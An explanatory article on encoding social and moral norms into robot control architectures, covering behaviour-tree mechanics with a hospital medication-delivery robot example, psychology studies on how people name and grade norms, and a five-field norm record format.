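# Representing social and moral norms in robot control architectures, including behaviour trees

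## What a norm is, and how a behaviour tree controls a robot

Social and moral norms are the rules of behaviour that members of a community follow and expect others to follow, such as knocking before entering a room or keeping a patient's illness confidential. A robot control architecture is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings and goals into movement. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists and roboticists have worked on putting norms into this software so that robots behave as the people around them expect. One candidate for representing norms is the behaviour tree, a tree-shaped program that game developers devised for computer-controlled characters and roboticists now widely use to select a robot's actions.

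A hospital robot might collect medication from the pharmacy, drive it to a patient's room and hand it over. The delivery is ordinary engineering, but the norms around it are harder to handle. Staff and patients would expect the robot to knock, lower its voice at night, wait outside while a doctor examines someone, and say nothing about the medication in front of visitors. Hardly any of these norms are written in a manual, some vary between wards, and they differ in importance, since disclosing a diagnosis is much worse than speaking loudly at noon.

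### A working definition

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. They call the share of people who follow the instruction its prevalence, and the degree to which people demand it of one another its normative demand, or demand strength.

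The terms in the definition are broad. An "action" can be a visible or mental act, an omission, or the bringing about of some outcome. An "instruction", according to the review version of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, can be one a person gives herself. Instructions include at least prescriptions (what one should do), prohibitions (what one must not do) and permissions (what one may do). The context includes the place and time, the event, the people present and their roles.

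On the ward, "knock before you enter a patient's room" passes both tests. Most people knock, and a nurse who sees a colleague walk in without knocking will object. Violations often bring such rebukes, but Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition, since a community might follow some norm so reliably that nobody ever had to punish a violation. In a note to *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and the psychologist Joseph Austerweil write that it is typically enough for a majority to follow a norm, and that the threshold may vary with the type of norm and the community.

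A rule that everyone demands but few people follow is a problem for this definition. Suppose every nurse insists on wiping down the trolleys between rooms, but hardly anyone does it on a busy shift. Under the prevalence condition, this rule is not a norm, or is at best a dying one. Some philosophers in the tradition of the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart would disagree, because they hold that a norm exists if enough people have the relevant attitude and enough of them know that others have it too. A robot builder can leave that dispute open, as long as the robot stores prevalence and demand as separate quantities. The robot can then wipe its tray because people demand it, whether or not the rule counts as a norm.

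### Preferences, habits, goals and values

The demand condition is the main test that separates norms from other things that guide behaviour. Malle and colleagues point out that many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other, so taking milk is a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm, because people do expect it of each other. Collective habits also fail the test. If nearly every porter takes the east lift, a robot that takes the west lift offends nobody. A machine that learns by watching can mistake such a habit for a norm like knocking, because counting how many people do something measures only how common it is.

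A norm differs from a goal in that it belongs to a community rather than to an agent. Getting the tablets to room 12 is the robot's goal even if no one on the ward cares how or when they arrive. The two can coincide, since a norm that prescribes an action can give the robot a new goal.

Values are more general than norms. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) describe values as ideals, such as loyalty or honesty, that people can achieve through many actions, and they expect norms to express the guidance that values give. For example, the norm "draw the curtain before you ask about symptoms" serves the value of privacy. A programmer can test whether the curtain is closed much more easily than whether the robot has respected privacy.

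### Conforming to a norm and complying with it

An agent can behave as a norm requires without representing the norm. In Malle and colleagues' terms, a person has a norm representation only if they know that the community follows the instruction and demands it. A person complies only if they know this and try to follow the instruction *because* of it. Conforming here means only that the behaviour matches the norm, for whatever reason.

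If the ward robot pauses for three seconds at each door because its door sensor is slow, and the patients take the pause for courtesy, it conforms by accident. If a programmer puts "play knocking sound" ahead of every "enter room", the robot conforms reliably, but its memory holds nothing about the people on the ward, and it would go on knocking even if they had all given up the practice years ago. The robot can also represent the norm without complying with it, if its memory holds a correct entry about knocking but the software that selects its actions never reads that entry.

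The meaning of "because" for a machine is debatable, but an engineer can at least give it a testable meaning by changing the stored demand for knocking, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes. The robot with the fixed knocking sound fails this test. A patient would not care, since the knock sounds the same, but the difference matters when the ward changes its practice or when someone asks the robot why it is standing outside the door.

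The robot also needs the representation to evaluate behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes an adopted norm as both guiding behaviour and serving as a standard for evaluating it. A fixed knock guides the robot's behaviour but gives it no standard to compare events against, so the robot cannot register that it or a visitor failed to knock.

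A robot would have only estimates of a norm's prevalence and demand, and some of them will be wrong. People can also be wrong about their communities. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, call it an illusory norm when an agent believes that others follow and expect something that they neither follow nor expect. We can still predict what the agent will do from the norm it perceives.

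### Social norms and moral norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. Moral norms deal with matters such as justice, well-being and rights. In 1983, the psychologist Elliot Turiel drew the classic distinction between conventional norms, which people treat as matters of agreement, and moral norms, which they treat as binding regardless of agreement. Researchers still disagree about how many types of norm there are. *Norms* (2025), a handbook chapter on norms in moral psychology, briefly mentions the debate and gives conventional, social, moral and legal norms as examples.

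A robot's designers may not have to settle whether conventional and moral norms are different in kind. People on the ward refrain from both talking loudly in the corridor and shoving a patient aside, and they demand that others do the same, so both prohibitions fit the definition of a norm. The two differ largely in strength, and one can see conventional and moral norms as two prototypes on a single scale. If so, one format that grades the strength of each demand can represent both. Scheutz seems to think along these lines in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), where he suggests starting with the law and larger principles, listing politeness alongside killing ("don't kill, don't steal, be polite"), and then adapting them to the local culture.

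If all the staff on a ward stopped objecting to jokes at the expense of confused patients, the definition implies that the moral norm against such jokes would have lapsed there, though most people would say the jokes were still wrong. A shared format can store the prohibition, but designers have to decide separately which entries the staff's opinion may change.

### Where a norm could enter the control software

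Roboticists divide control software into layers, though not always in the same way. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into statements about the world, such as "the door of room 12 is closed" or "someone is in the bed". Planning works out a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Action selection determines which action runs now and switches to another when circumstances change. Motor control turns "drive to room 12" into wheel speeds, many times a second. Behaviour trees belong to action selection. *Introduction to behavior trees* (Robohub, 2021), by the robotics engineer Sebastian Castro, describes them as a layer between planning and execution.

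Norms could be built into any of these layers. The other layers can apply a norm in the right situation only if perception supplies the facts that norm depends on, such as the hour and whether the patient is asleep.

Malle and colleagues propose that each type of norm affects planning differently. Prescriptions generate goals, and the strength of the demand sets each goal's priority. Permissions affirm goals that the robot already has. Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence. Checking every path the planner considers against every norm would soon require too much computation, so the robot has to narrow down the norms first, for instance by working in only a few contexts. Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, also start from the robot's goals in their approach to reasoning about changing normative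 situations.

In action selection, a norm can be a guard, a condition that must hold before an action starts and, if the software checks it again, while the action runs. In motor control, a norm becomes a numerical limit, such as a maximum speed past the beds, a minimum distance from people, or a maximum loudspeaker volume.

Each choice has a drawback. A planner can apply a norm several steps ahead, for example by choosing a longer route because the short one passes a room of sleeping patients, but the plan becomes outdated when somebody moves. A guard responds almost at once but checks only the next action, so the robot may travel all the way to room 12 before the guard stops it from going in. A speed limit in the motor controller holds even if the layers above it fail, but the controller has no information about why the limit exists and cannot lift it in an emergency unless another layer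 intervenes. A robot with many norms will probably need to combine several of these options.

### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree structures how a robot or game character switches between tasks. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) traces it to the computer game industry, where developers wanted to build characters' behaviour from parts they could test and reuse. Roboticists have since used it for trucks, industrial arms and Jibo, a social robot for the home.

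A behaviour tree has a root at the top. Its inner nodes are control-flow nodes, which direct the execution, and its leaves are actions and conditions, which connect the tree to the rest of the robot's software. The root sends out a signal, called a tick, at a fixed frequency, and the tick travels down through the tree. A node executes only if it receives a tick. It immediately returns a status to its parent, which is success if the node has achieved its goal, running if it is still working, and failure otherwise.

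The usual alternative to a behaviour tree is the finite state machine, in which the robot is always in one state and moves to another along explicit transitions. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a state machine resumes each tick from the previous state, while a behaviour tree starts each tick from the root. Control can therefore pass between distant parts of the tree without an explicit transition between them. A state machine that must be able to switch from any activity to any other needs n(n − 1) transitions for n activities, so ten activities need ninety.

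Colledanchise and Ögren distinguish six kinds of node:

| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | all children succeed | one child fails | one child is running |
| Fallback | one child succeeds | all children fail | one child is running |
| Parallel | at least M of N children succeed | more than N − M children fail | otherwise |
| Decorator | depends on its own rule | depends on its own rule | depends on its own rule |
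| Action | on completion | if completion is impossible | until completion |
| Condition | the proposition is true | the proposition is false | never |

Sequences and fallbacks tick their children from left to right. A sequence stops at the first child that does not succeed, which suits steps that depend on each other. A fallback, which some libraries call a selector, stops at the first child that does not fail, which suits a list of alternatives. A parallel node ticks all its children, though according to Robohub they still take turns within each tick rather than truly running in parallel. A decorator has a single child and changes its status or limits its ticks. It might swap success and failure, or let the robot try three times to dock at the pharmacy hatch before giving up.

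Nodes share data through a blackboard, a common memory in which each item has a name. The pharmacy's order might store "12" there under the name `target_room`. Because the driving action reads the room number from the blackboard, the same branch of the tree works for every room on the ward.

The full logic of the two main control-flow nodes given here follows *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2025), which adds an explicit instruction to halt any action that should no longer run.

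```
Sequence:
  for each child, from left to right:
    status = tick(child)
    if status is RUNNING or FAILURE:
      halt every later child that is still running
      return status
  return SUCCESS

Fallback:
  for each child, from left to right:
    status = tick(child)
    if status is RUNNING or SUCCESS:
      halt every later child that is still running
      return status
  return FAILURE
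```

### Two ticks of a delivery

Here is a small tree for the hospital robot, with no norms in it yet.

```
Sequence: deliver medication
├─ Fallback: have the medication
│  ├─ Condition: medication in tray?
│  └─ Action: collect from pharmacy
├─ Fallback: be at the bedside
│  ├─ Condition: at the bedside?
│  └─ Action: drive to room 12
└─ Action: hand over medication
```

Both fallbacks follow a common pattern, which is to check whether something is already the case before acting to bring it about.

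At tick 1, the robot is in the corridor with the tablets in its tray. The tick goes from the root to the fallback "have the medication" and then to the condition "medication in tray?", which returns success. The fallback therefore returns success without ticking "collect from pharmacy". The sequence moves on to the fallback "be at the bedside". Its condition "at the bedside?" returns failure, so the fallback ticks "drive to room 12". The robot starts driving and the action returns running. The fallback then returns running, and so does the sequence, without ticking "hand over medication".

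Before tick 2, a nurse takes the box out of the tray as the robot passes. The tick starts from the root again and reaches "medication in tray?", which now returns failure. The fallback tries its other child, "collect from pharmacy", which starts and returns running. When the sequence receives this status, it halts every later child that is still running. It therefore halts "be at the bedside", which in turn halts "drive to room 12", and the robot abandons its trip to the patient. The root returns running.

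Because the tree checks the tray on every tick, it can handle an empty tray in the corridor without the designer having foreseen it. But when the patient lifts the box out of the tray, "medication in tray?" fails again, and the robot sets off for the pharmacy in the middle of the handover. The designer can prevent this by placing the whole sequence under another fallback, after the condition "patient has the medication?". Once that condition succeeds, the delivery is over and the rest of the tree halts.

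### Halting actions and remembering results

Halting is more complicated than it looks in the pseudocode. An action node has to pass the signal on to whatever it controls, such as a navigation module, and Ghiorzi and colleagues have to assume that the module stops within a single tick. They also leave unsolved the problem that a sequence ticks the new child before halting the old one, so both may briefly be active. In tick 2, "collect from pharmacy" gives the navigation module a new destination before "drive to room 12" has stopped. If the old action halts by cancelling the module's current destination, it cancels the new one. At present, the people who write the actions must prevent this case by case.

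The nodes described so far start from their leftmost child on every tick, which suits conditions but can be absurd for actions. If "greet the patient" comes before "hand over medication" in such a sequence, the robot will greet the patient again on every tick of the handover. A sequence with memory resumes at the child that was running and skips those that have already succeeded, until the whole sequence succeeds or fails. Colledanchise and Ögren note that the designer can get the same effect without memory by adding conditions, such as "already greeted?" in this example.

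A sequence with memory, however, does not recheck steps that have already succeeded. If the root of the delivery tree had been one, it would have gone straight to "be at the bedside" on tick 2, and the robot would have arrived in room 12 with an empty tray. The type of node determines whether the software checks a guard once or keeps checking it. Conflicting names make it easy to pick the wrong type. A comparison of terms by Ghiorzi and colleagues shows that Colledanchise and Ögren's Sequence is called ReactiveSequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, a popular C++ library, whose own Sequence has memory. Anyone who copies a tree from the textbook into the library and keeps the node names loses the rechecking without any warning.

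The confusion probably also explains part of a disagreement about what behaviour trees are good for. Colledanchise and Ögren count quick reaction to changes among the main strengths of behaviour trees. Castro, writing on Robohub, considers state machines more reactive. His example is a tree that checks the battery only at the start of a task, because its sequence does not return to earlier children. He adds that reactive sequences would supply the missing check but make the design more complicated.

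### From the 2015 proposal to behaviour trees

Scheutz told Tufts Now that he began implementing normative reasoning for robots in 2014. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) then published *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* in the proceedings of a conference on robot ethics. They asked what the human capacity for norms consists of and how one might implement it in a robot. They defined norms cognitively, in terms of what an agent believes, which left room for illusory norms. The 2019 definition instead sets conditions that the community must meet, and treats the agent's knowledge of them separately.

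The US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) announced the end of a project that Malle led at Brown and Tufts, and credited it with a model of human norms that programmers can code into machines and an algorithm that learns norms from human data. Reza Ghanadan, the agency's programme manager, said that nobody yet knew how to build "meaningful norm processing" into an effective computational architecture. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, including Malle and Austerweil, worked on the modelling side of the same problem in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*.

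In 2019 Malle, Bello and Scheutz still found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. They listed six properties that such a model would have to capture and derived a requirement for the robot from each. In 2020 the Brown group proposed a procedure for implementing norms in a particular robot, with a robot nurse assistant as one example. Researchers first find out which norms the community holds. They then implement those norms in a program without a body, let people correct its proposals in a game, and repeat the cycle. They deploy the physical robot only when the evaluations show it to be reliable. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (2021), Malle, Austerweil and colleagues returned to the psychology of norms.

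None of this settled what kind of control software should implement the norms. Malle, Eric Rosen, Vivienne Chi and Ramesh took up that question in *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023). They examined which cognitive and social properties of human norms a robot's architecture can implement, and reviewed earlier computational approaches. They argued that behaviour trees are promising and discussed the challenges they leave unsolved.

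## What psychology has found about how people hold norms

In 2019, Malle and colleagues listed six properties of human norms: several norm types, context sensitivity, prevalence, graded demand, the resolution of conflicts by demand, and structured organisation. An earlier list, in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, had four: flexible learning, structured representations, context-sensitive activation, and continuous updating. The later list omits learning but describes in more detail what a stored norm contains.

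Some of these properties are cognitive, which means they concern how one mind stores and retrieves norms. Others are social, which means they are facts about a community. A designer can build the cognitive properties into a robot's software, but the robot can only estimate the social ones.

| Property | Kind | What a robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several norm types | cognitive | a label on each norm, with a different effect on planning for each label |
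| Context sensitivity | cognitive | a way to recognise the situation and call up the norms that belong to it |
| Prevalence | social | an estimate of how many people follow the norm, and a way to correct it |
| Graded demand | social | a degree of strength for each norm, based on what people say and how they react |
| Conflict resolution by demand | cognitive | a procedure for finding the least serious violation |
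| Structured organisation | cognitive | links between norms that belong together |

Part of the list follows from the definition of a norm. If a norm is an instruction for a context, then norms depend on context, and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers can still measure how much norms differ between contexts and test whether seeing a place is enough to bring its norms to mind.

### Asking people to name norms

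In a norm-generation study reported in 2020, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw four photographs from a set of eight: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public toilet and a vegetable harvest. Each scene came with a role, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. Participants then had 60 seconds to type as many answers as they could to one question. The question was what one is "supposed to do here" in half of the design and "not allowed to do here" in the other half.

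Two assistants merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book". The researchers then took the ten most frequent norms for each scene, giving 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Seventy of the prescriptions appeared in the top ten of only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions. People also named about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and agreed less about which prohibitions applied.

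The generation study with 119 participants that Malle and colleagues published in 2021 is probably the same experiment. The scenes, questions and time limit are identical, and the extra people seem to be a third group, who answered what one is "allowed to do here". If the three groups were equal in size, the other two had about 80 people. The share of unique prescriptions is again exactly 87.5%, with five norms that each recur in one other scene. The count of unique prohibitions rises only from 37 to 39, perhaps because the researchers sorted some answers differently. In 2017 Sarathy and colleagues described what looks like an earlier stage of the same experiment, with 100 participants. Counting these as three independent findings would be a mistake.

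The 2021 paper also summarises a replication with new participants, 120 for each norm type. Prohibitions were again fewer, less widely shared and less specific to their scenes. The replication also helps address the concern that people may simply type whatever a picture brings to mind. When the researchers asked for such associations directly, only one of the top ten prescriptions for the restaurant matched any of the top ten associations. When asked what they would *want* to do, people gave answers that overlapped with the prescriptions but clearly differed from them.

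Anything people are supposed to do is logically also allowed, but in these data 30 of the 80 top prescriptions were missing from the top permissions for the same scene. People apparently do not bother to mention that a required action is allowed. A robot should therefore derive such permissions from its prescriptions, because a survey of what people say is allowed would miss many of them.

The 87.5% figure probably exaggerates how specific prescriptions are to their context. A norm that came eleventh in another scene counts as absent from it, and scenes such as a cave and a boardroom have little in common. The hospital robot, by contrast, moves between a patient's room with a visitor in it and the same room with a doctor. Most norms will be the same in both contexts, and the robot has to notice the few that change.

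### Recognising norms

Malle's group used a second task, norm detection, to see whether people recognise norms that they might not think to name. Participants saw a scene and then 14 actions, one at a time, and pressed a key to answer a question about each. Some participants were asked whether they should do the action there, others whether they were allowed to, and others whether they were forbidden to. Seven of the actions were "local", meaning that people in the first study had often named them for that scene. The other seven were "nonlocal" and came from the lists for other scenes.

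In the version that Malle and colleagues reported in 2020, with 100 participants and four scenes, people accepted local prescriptions 92 to 93% of the time and nonlocal ones about half the time. Prohibitions showed a much smaller difference. The 100 participants are very likely part of the sample of 360 recruits that Malle and colleagues described in 2021, which covered all eight scenes and included permissions. The larger sample gave these results:

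| Norm type | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time for a local "yes" | Time for a nonlocal "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

The researchers left out 17 people who had said "yes" to five or fewer of their 28 local actions. These people may well have misunderstood the task, but leaving them out raises the overall acceptance rate by at most about five percentage points, which does not change the general finding.

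The "yes" answers to nonlocal actions qualify the first study, because if people accept half of the prescriptions that come from other scenes, many norms must apply well beyond the scene that brings them to mind. Malle and colleagues suggest that such norms may apply more weakly in those other scenes. A robot that switched its norms fully on or off whenever it entered a new room could not represent these weaker norms.

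People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones, which suggests that the picture had brought those norms to mind before the question appeared. This fits the view that norms are largely automatic. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes everyday appropriate behaviour as mostly fast and habitual, and argues that well-learned norms still guide people when they are under time pressure or busy with a memory task.

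The speed may also be explained by association. "Reading" is more closely associated with a library than "filling boxes" is, so the picture may have made the word easier to process, whether or not reading is a norm. The replication is evidence against this, because what people associated with the restaurant had so little in common with what is prescribed there. But that result concerns what people named rather than how fast they responded, and it was reported for only one scene.

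### Why prohibitions behave differently

Malle and colleagues found that prescriptions come to mind before prohibitions, even though people tend to give bad things more weight than good ones. They suggest that people need prescriptions to know what to do when they enter a place, whereas a prohibition matters only once somebody is thinking of doing what it rules out. There is no limit to the things one must not do in a library, so thinking of them all at the door would waste effort. In their example, beaches that forbid nudity need an explicit rule because some other beaches permit it, but no beach needs an explicit rule against murder.

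If this is right, a picture of a scene should not help people recognise local prohibitions faster than nonlocal ones, and it did not. People recognised local prohibitions more slowly. Malle and colleagues could not readily explain this reversal, and a further replication with new scenes, still in progress when they wrote, showed equal times. People also took longer to decide that an action was *not* forbidden (1,779 ms) than that it was not prescribed (1,443 ms). Deciding that an action was not permitted took 1,715 ms, almost as long as the judgements about prohibitions, which makes sense because to say that an action is not permitted is to say that it is forbidden.

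The wording of the questions explains only a little of the difference. Negations take longer to process, and people did answer questions worded with "not allowed" about 100 ms more slowly than those worded with "forbidden". But they still answered the "forbidden" questions more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions.

The possibility that prohibitions simply apply in more places is harder to rule out. Malle and colleagues reply with d′ (d-prime), a measure of how well people tell two classes of item apart, which is zero if they cannot. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, and the researchers conclude that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones. However, d′ treats every "yes" to a nonlocal action as an error. If "shouting" comes from the library's list and a participant answers that it is forbidden in the boardroom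 too, the answer is correct but still lowers the score. The reaction times are better evidence, because wide application alone would not make people slow.

The scenes were also calm. Malle and colleagues grant that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind, so the asymmetry could be smaller in the dangerous parts of a hospital, such as the X-ray room.

The results suggest that the robot should handle the two types of norm at different moments. It would call up the prescriptions when it enters a context, and check each action it considers against the prohibitions. Malle and colleagues also want the robot to have the prescriptions ready wherever it goes, because the people there will think of them immediately and expect it to follow them. In 2019 Malle and colleagues had suggested that the robot could compare each new goal with these prescriptions and ask for clarification if nothing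 matched.

Copying people is riskier with prohibitions, because people can leave most of them unspoken when they never consider the prohibited actions. A planner searching for the shortest path to the far side of a patient's bed may well evaluate a route over the drip line, but hardly anyone given a minute to list what is not allowed in the room would type "driving over the drip line". The generation task finds the prohibitions that people need to remind each other of, and a designer has to add the ones that only a robot would need.

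### How many people follow a norm

The evidence for prevalence is weaker than it looks, because participants were asked to name or recognise norms and nobody observed their behaviour. In 2019 Malle and colleagues gave "prevalence rates" for the eight most common norms in their scenes, from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These are the shares of participants who *named* each norm. In 2020 the group used the share who recognised a norm as an index of its prevalence, and in 2021 it called the naming rate "community agreement", which is a better description.

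The measures can differ widely. Sarathy and colleagues reported that 32% of participants named using computers as something one may do in a library. Another group, shown the seven most common library permissions, including this one, accepted them 99% of the time. Neither figure measures how many visitors use the computers. On the ward, nearly every nurse would recognise the norm of cleaning one's hands at the door, fewer might think of it when asked for a list, and the number who actually do it may differ from both.

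The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of expectation. As *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises her account, an empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. Following a fashion depends only on empirical expectations, while queuing depends on both kinds. Answers to a question such as "What are you supposed to do here?" mainly reflect normative expectations, so a robot also needs evidence about what people do to estimate prevalence. Malle and colleagues propose that the designer supply a starting value, which the robot then corrects by watching people and asking them about their practices.

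The robot cannot always work out demand from prevalence, or prevalence from demand. The two usually go together, and Malle and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, demand rises in a straight line with prevalence and with other factors, such as how serious the consequences are. But they also describe cases in which one is high and the other low. Demand can persist after a community changes and most people stop following the norm, as may have happened with the trolleys that hardly any nurse wipes down. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody insists on much, if following it benefits them anyway.

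### From "frowned upon" to "forbidden"

Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, traditionally treats an action as prescribed, permitted or prohibited, with no degrees. By that standard, talking on the phone in a train and pushing a passenger to the ground are both prohibited. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) studied the words people use to teach each other norms, to test whether they make finer distinctions.

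In the first of four online studies, 120 people ranked 23 English terms by how strongly each prescribes or prohibits an action. In the second, nearly 400 people rated terms in shorter lists on a scale from 1 to 10. The two methods gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between average ranks and average ratings. Terms that appeared in two lists received nearly the same rating in both, so the other terms in a list made little difference.

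The third study, with 202 participants, used a scale from 1 to 11 and asked people to imagine that they were learning the norms of a new community. It also covered permissions. "Discretionary" came out as neutral, while "permitted" leaned slightly towards encouragement and "tolerated" slightly towards discouragement. In the fourth study, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms. Malle then kept the five prescriptions and five prohibitions that were clearly distinct from their neighbours by both methods:

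| Prescription | Mean strength (1–11) | Prohibition | Mean strength (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

In the last study, the average correlation between one participant's answers and the whole group's was between 0.74 and 0.83. A few people's order ran against the group's, perhaps because they had read the scale backwards. Malle left them out of the final means, but agreement was high even with them included. People evidently share an order for these words, so a robot that hears a nurse call something "frowned upon" can safely place it below something she calls "unacceptable".

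Malle leaves open whether the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" is as large as the step from "encouraged" to "called for", although each step is about one point in the participants' ratings. He also notes that a word's strength may depend on the action it describes, so an "unacceptable" noise and an "unacceptable" injury might not be equally bad. The participants rated the words without any actions attached.

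Malle takes the fact that different words can stand for the same level as a sign that the grades are mentally real, which seems a little hasty. In the second study, "called for" and "expected" received the same rating. That suggests English has two words for one level, but it doesn't follow that people attach such a level to knocking on a door. A more direct test would be to have staff grade the norms of their own ward and see whether the grades predict how they react when someone breaks one, as Malle expects they would.

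### When norms conflict

Malle and colleagues define a norm conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. For example, the robot should announce itself before it enters a room, but at night it should also be silent. Some norms demand more strongly than others, so some violations are worse, and Malle and colleagues infer that people and robots must consider these differences when deciding what to do.

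This is inferred from the previous property, and none of the experiments described here gave participants conflicting norms. People may not weigh norms so neatly. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* attributes their ease in ordinary social life to habits built through repeated experience, and so predicts that they will struggle when norms conflict. If so, comparing demands is still a sensible rule for a robot, but it may not describe what people do.

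A typical conflict sets a prescription against a prohibition, but the ratings of norm terms cannot yet be used to compare the two, because separate groups of people rated each type. "Called for" and "unacceptable" both have a mean of 7.31, yet no participant judged whether doing something unacceptable is as bad as failing to do something called for. A designer who wants to put both types on one scale has to ask people to compare them directly.

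### Do norms form networks?

The last property is the most speculative. Malle and colleagues suppose that the norms for a context form a network, with the strong or widely shared ones at the core and the others at the edge. Each node would be an instruction with its demand strength, and each link would give the probability that two norms come to mind in the same context. They expect many tight clusters with short paths between them, a "small world" pattern that researchers have found in memory for word meanings.

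In their preliminary evidence, the norms people named for a scene such as the library clustered together, and people tended to name the widely shared ones first. In the 2017 data, "studying" was the second most common library permission and came up early in people's lists, while the rarer "using computers" came up much later. But across all scenes and norm types, the correlation between order and agreement is only −0.26, so naming order accounts for about 7% of the variation in how many people share a norm. Chi (2021), in *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, reports that prescriptions and prohibitions also differ in how they are organised, but this is a single clause in a conference talk abstract.

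Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of a network of norms. Two norms might come to mind together because memory links them, or only because their triggers occur in the same places. In a library, the shelves might bring one norm to mind and the reading desks another, even if memory doesn't link the two. Researchers could test for a link by mentioning one norm away from any scene and measuring whether people then recognise the other faster.

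A designer also cannot simply organize norms the way a vocabulary is organized. Malle and colleagues point out that tables and chairs are closely linked in memory for meanings, but one should eat at the table and sit on the chair, not the reverse. Until there is better evidence, a plain list of norms for each context, sorted by strength, would serve the hospital robot about as well as a network.

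### From photographs to a hospital ward

The participants in all these studies were English speakers on an online work platform. In the generation study, their average age was about 35 and 82% were white. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, and found that societies differ in how permissive they are, both in general and for particular behaviours in particular situations. The content of the norms in Malle's studies is therefore local. The difference in speed between prescriptions and prohibitions could still be universal, but samples like these cannot establish that.

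The researchers also chose only public places, because they expected people to share more norms there. A patient's room is at least partly private, so the patient, the family and the night nurse may well agree less about how people should behave there than strangers do about a library.

A still photograph with a stated role also gives the participant much of the context, which doesn't change while they think. On the ward, a doctor can come through the door in the middle of a handover and change the context, and the robot has to notice this for itself.

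Finally, participants only had to state norms, and what people state can differ from what guides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sincerely rejects sexist norms but still catches himself watching and judging women by them. Tests for machines can avoid this problem by looking at actions. *NormAct* (2026) places an artificial planner in simulated scenes where it can reach an ordinary goal with or without violating an unstated norm, such as crossing a road at the crosswalk. It also compares the planner's behaviour with and without a prompt about the norm. A comparable study of people would record whether they knock as well as whether they say people should.

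## Writing a norm down in a form a robot can use

A survey of a ward's norms yields phrases such as "be quiet" and "announce yourself". Before a robot can use them, someone has to turn each phrase into a data structure that the rest of the robot's software can read. In 2020 Malle and colleagues proposed a structure with five fields:

N = (S, C, A, D, P)

A norm record gives values for five fields: community (S), context (C), action (A), demand strength (D) and prevalence (P).

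### The five fields

The community field determines whose demands count. Two wards may have different customs about knocking, so the robot needs a separate record for each. If staff and patients on the same ward disagree, the designer has to decide whether they form one community or two.

The context field holds conditions that the robot can check, such as being in a patient's room or delivering medication. It should also include the robot's role, since a doctor may stay in the room during an examination but the robot must keep out.

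The action field may need to describe more than a single action. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish actions, such as reading, from states, such as being quiet, which the robot has to maintain as long as the context lasts. Order can also matter, because announcing yourself is of little use once you have reached the bed. Malle and colleagues note that "do X before Y" needs a richer way of describing actions, such as linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

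Demand strength ranges from −1 to +1. It is negative for prohibitions, 0 for permissions and positive for prescriptions, and values further from 0 represent stronger norms. Prevalence is a share between 0 and 1.

Here are five illustrative records for the hospital robot:

| Community (S) | Context (C) | Action (A) | Demand (D) | Prevalence (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ward | in a patient's room, and the patient asks a question | answer the question | +0.6 | 0.90 |
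| the ward | in a patient's room, delivering medication | announce yourself | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| the ward | in a patient's room | be quiet | +0.4 | 0.70 |
| the ward | anywhere, during a task | be efficient | +0.3 | 0.60 |
| the ward | at the door, while a doctor examines the patient | enter the room | −0.8 | 0.95 |

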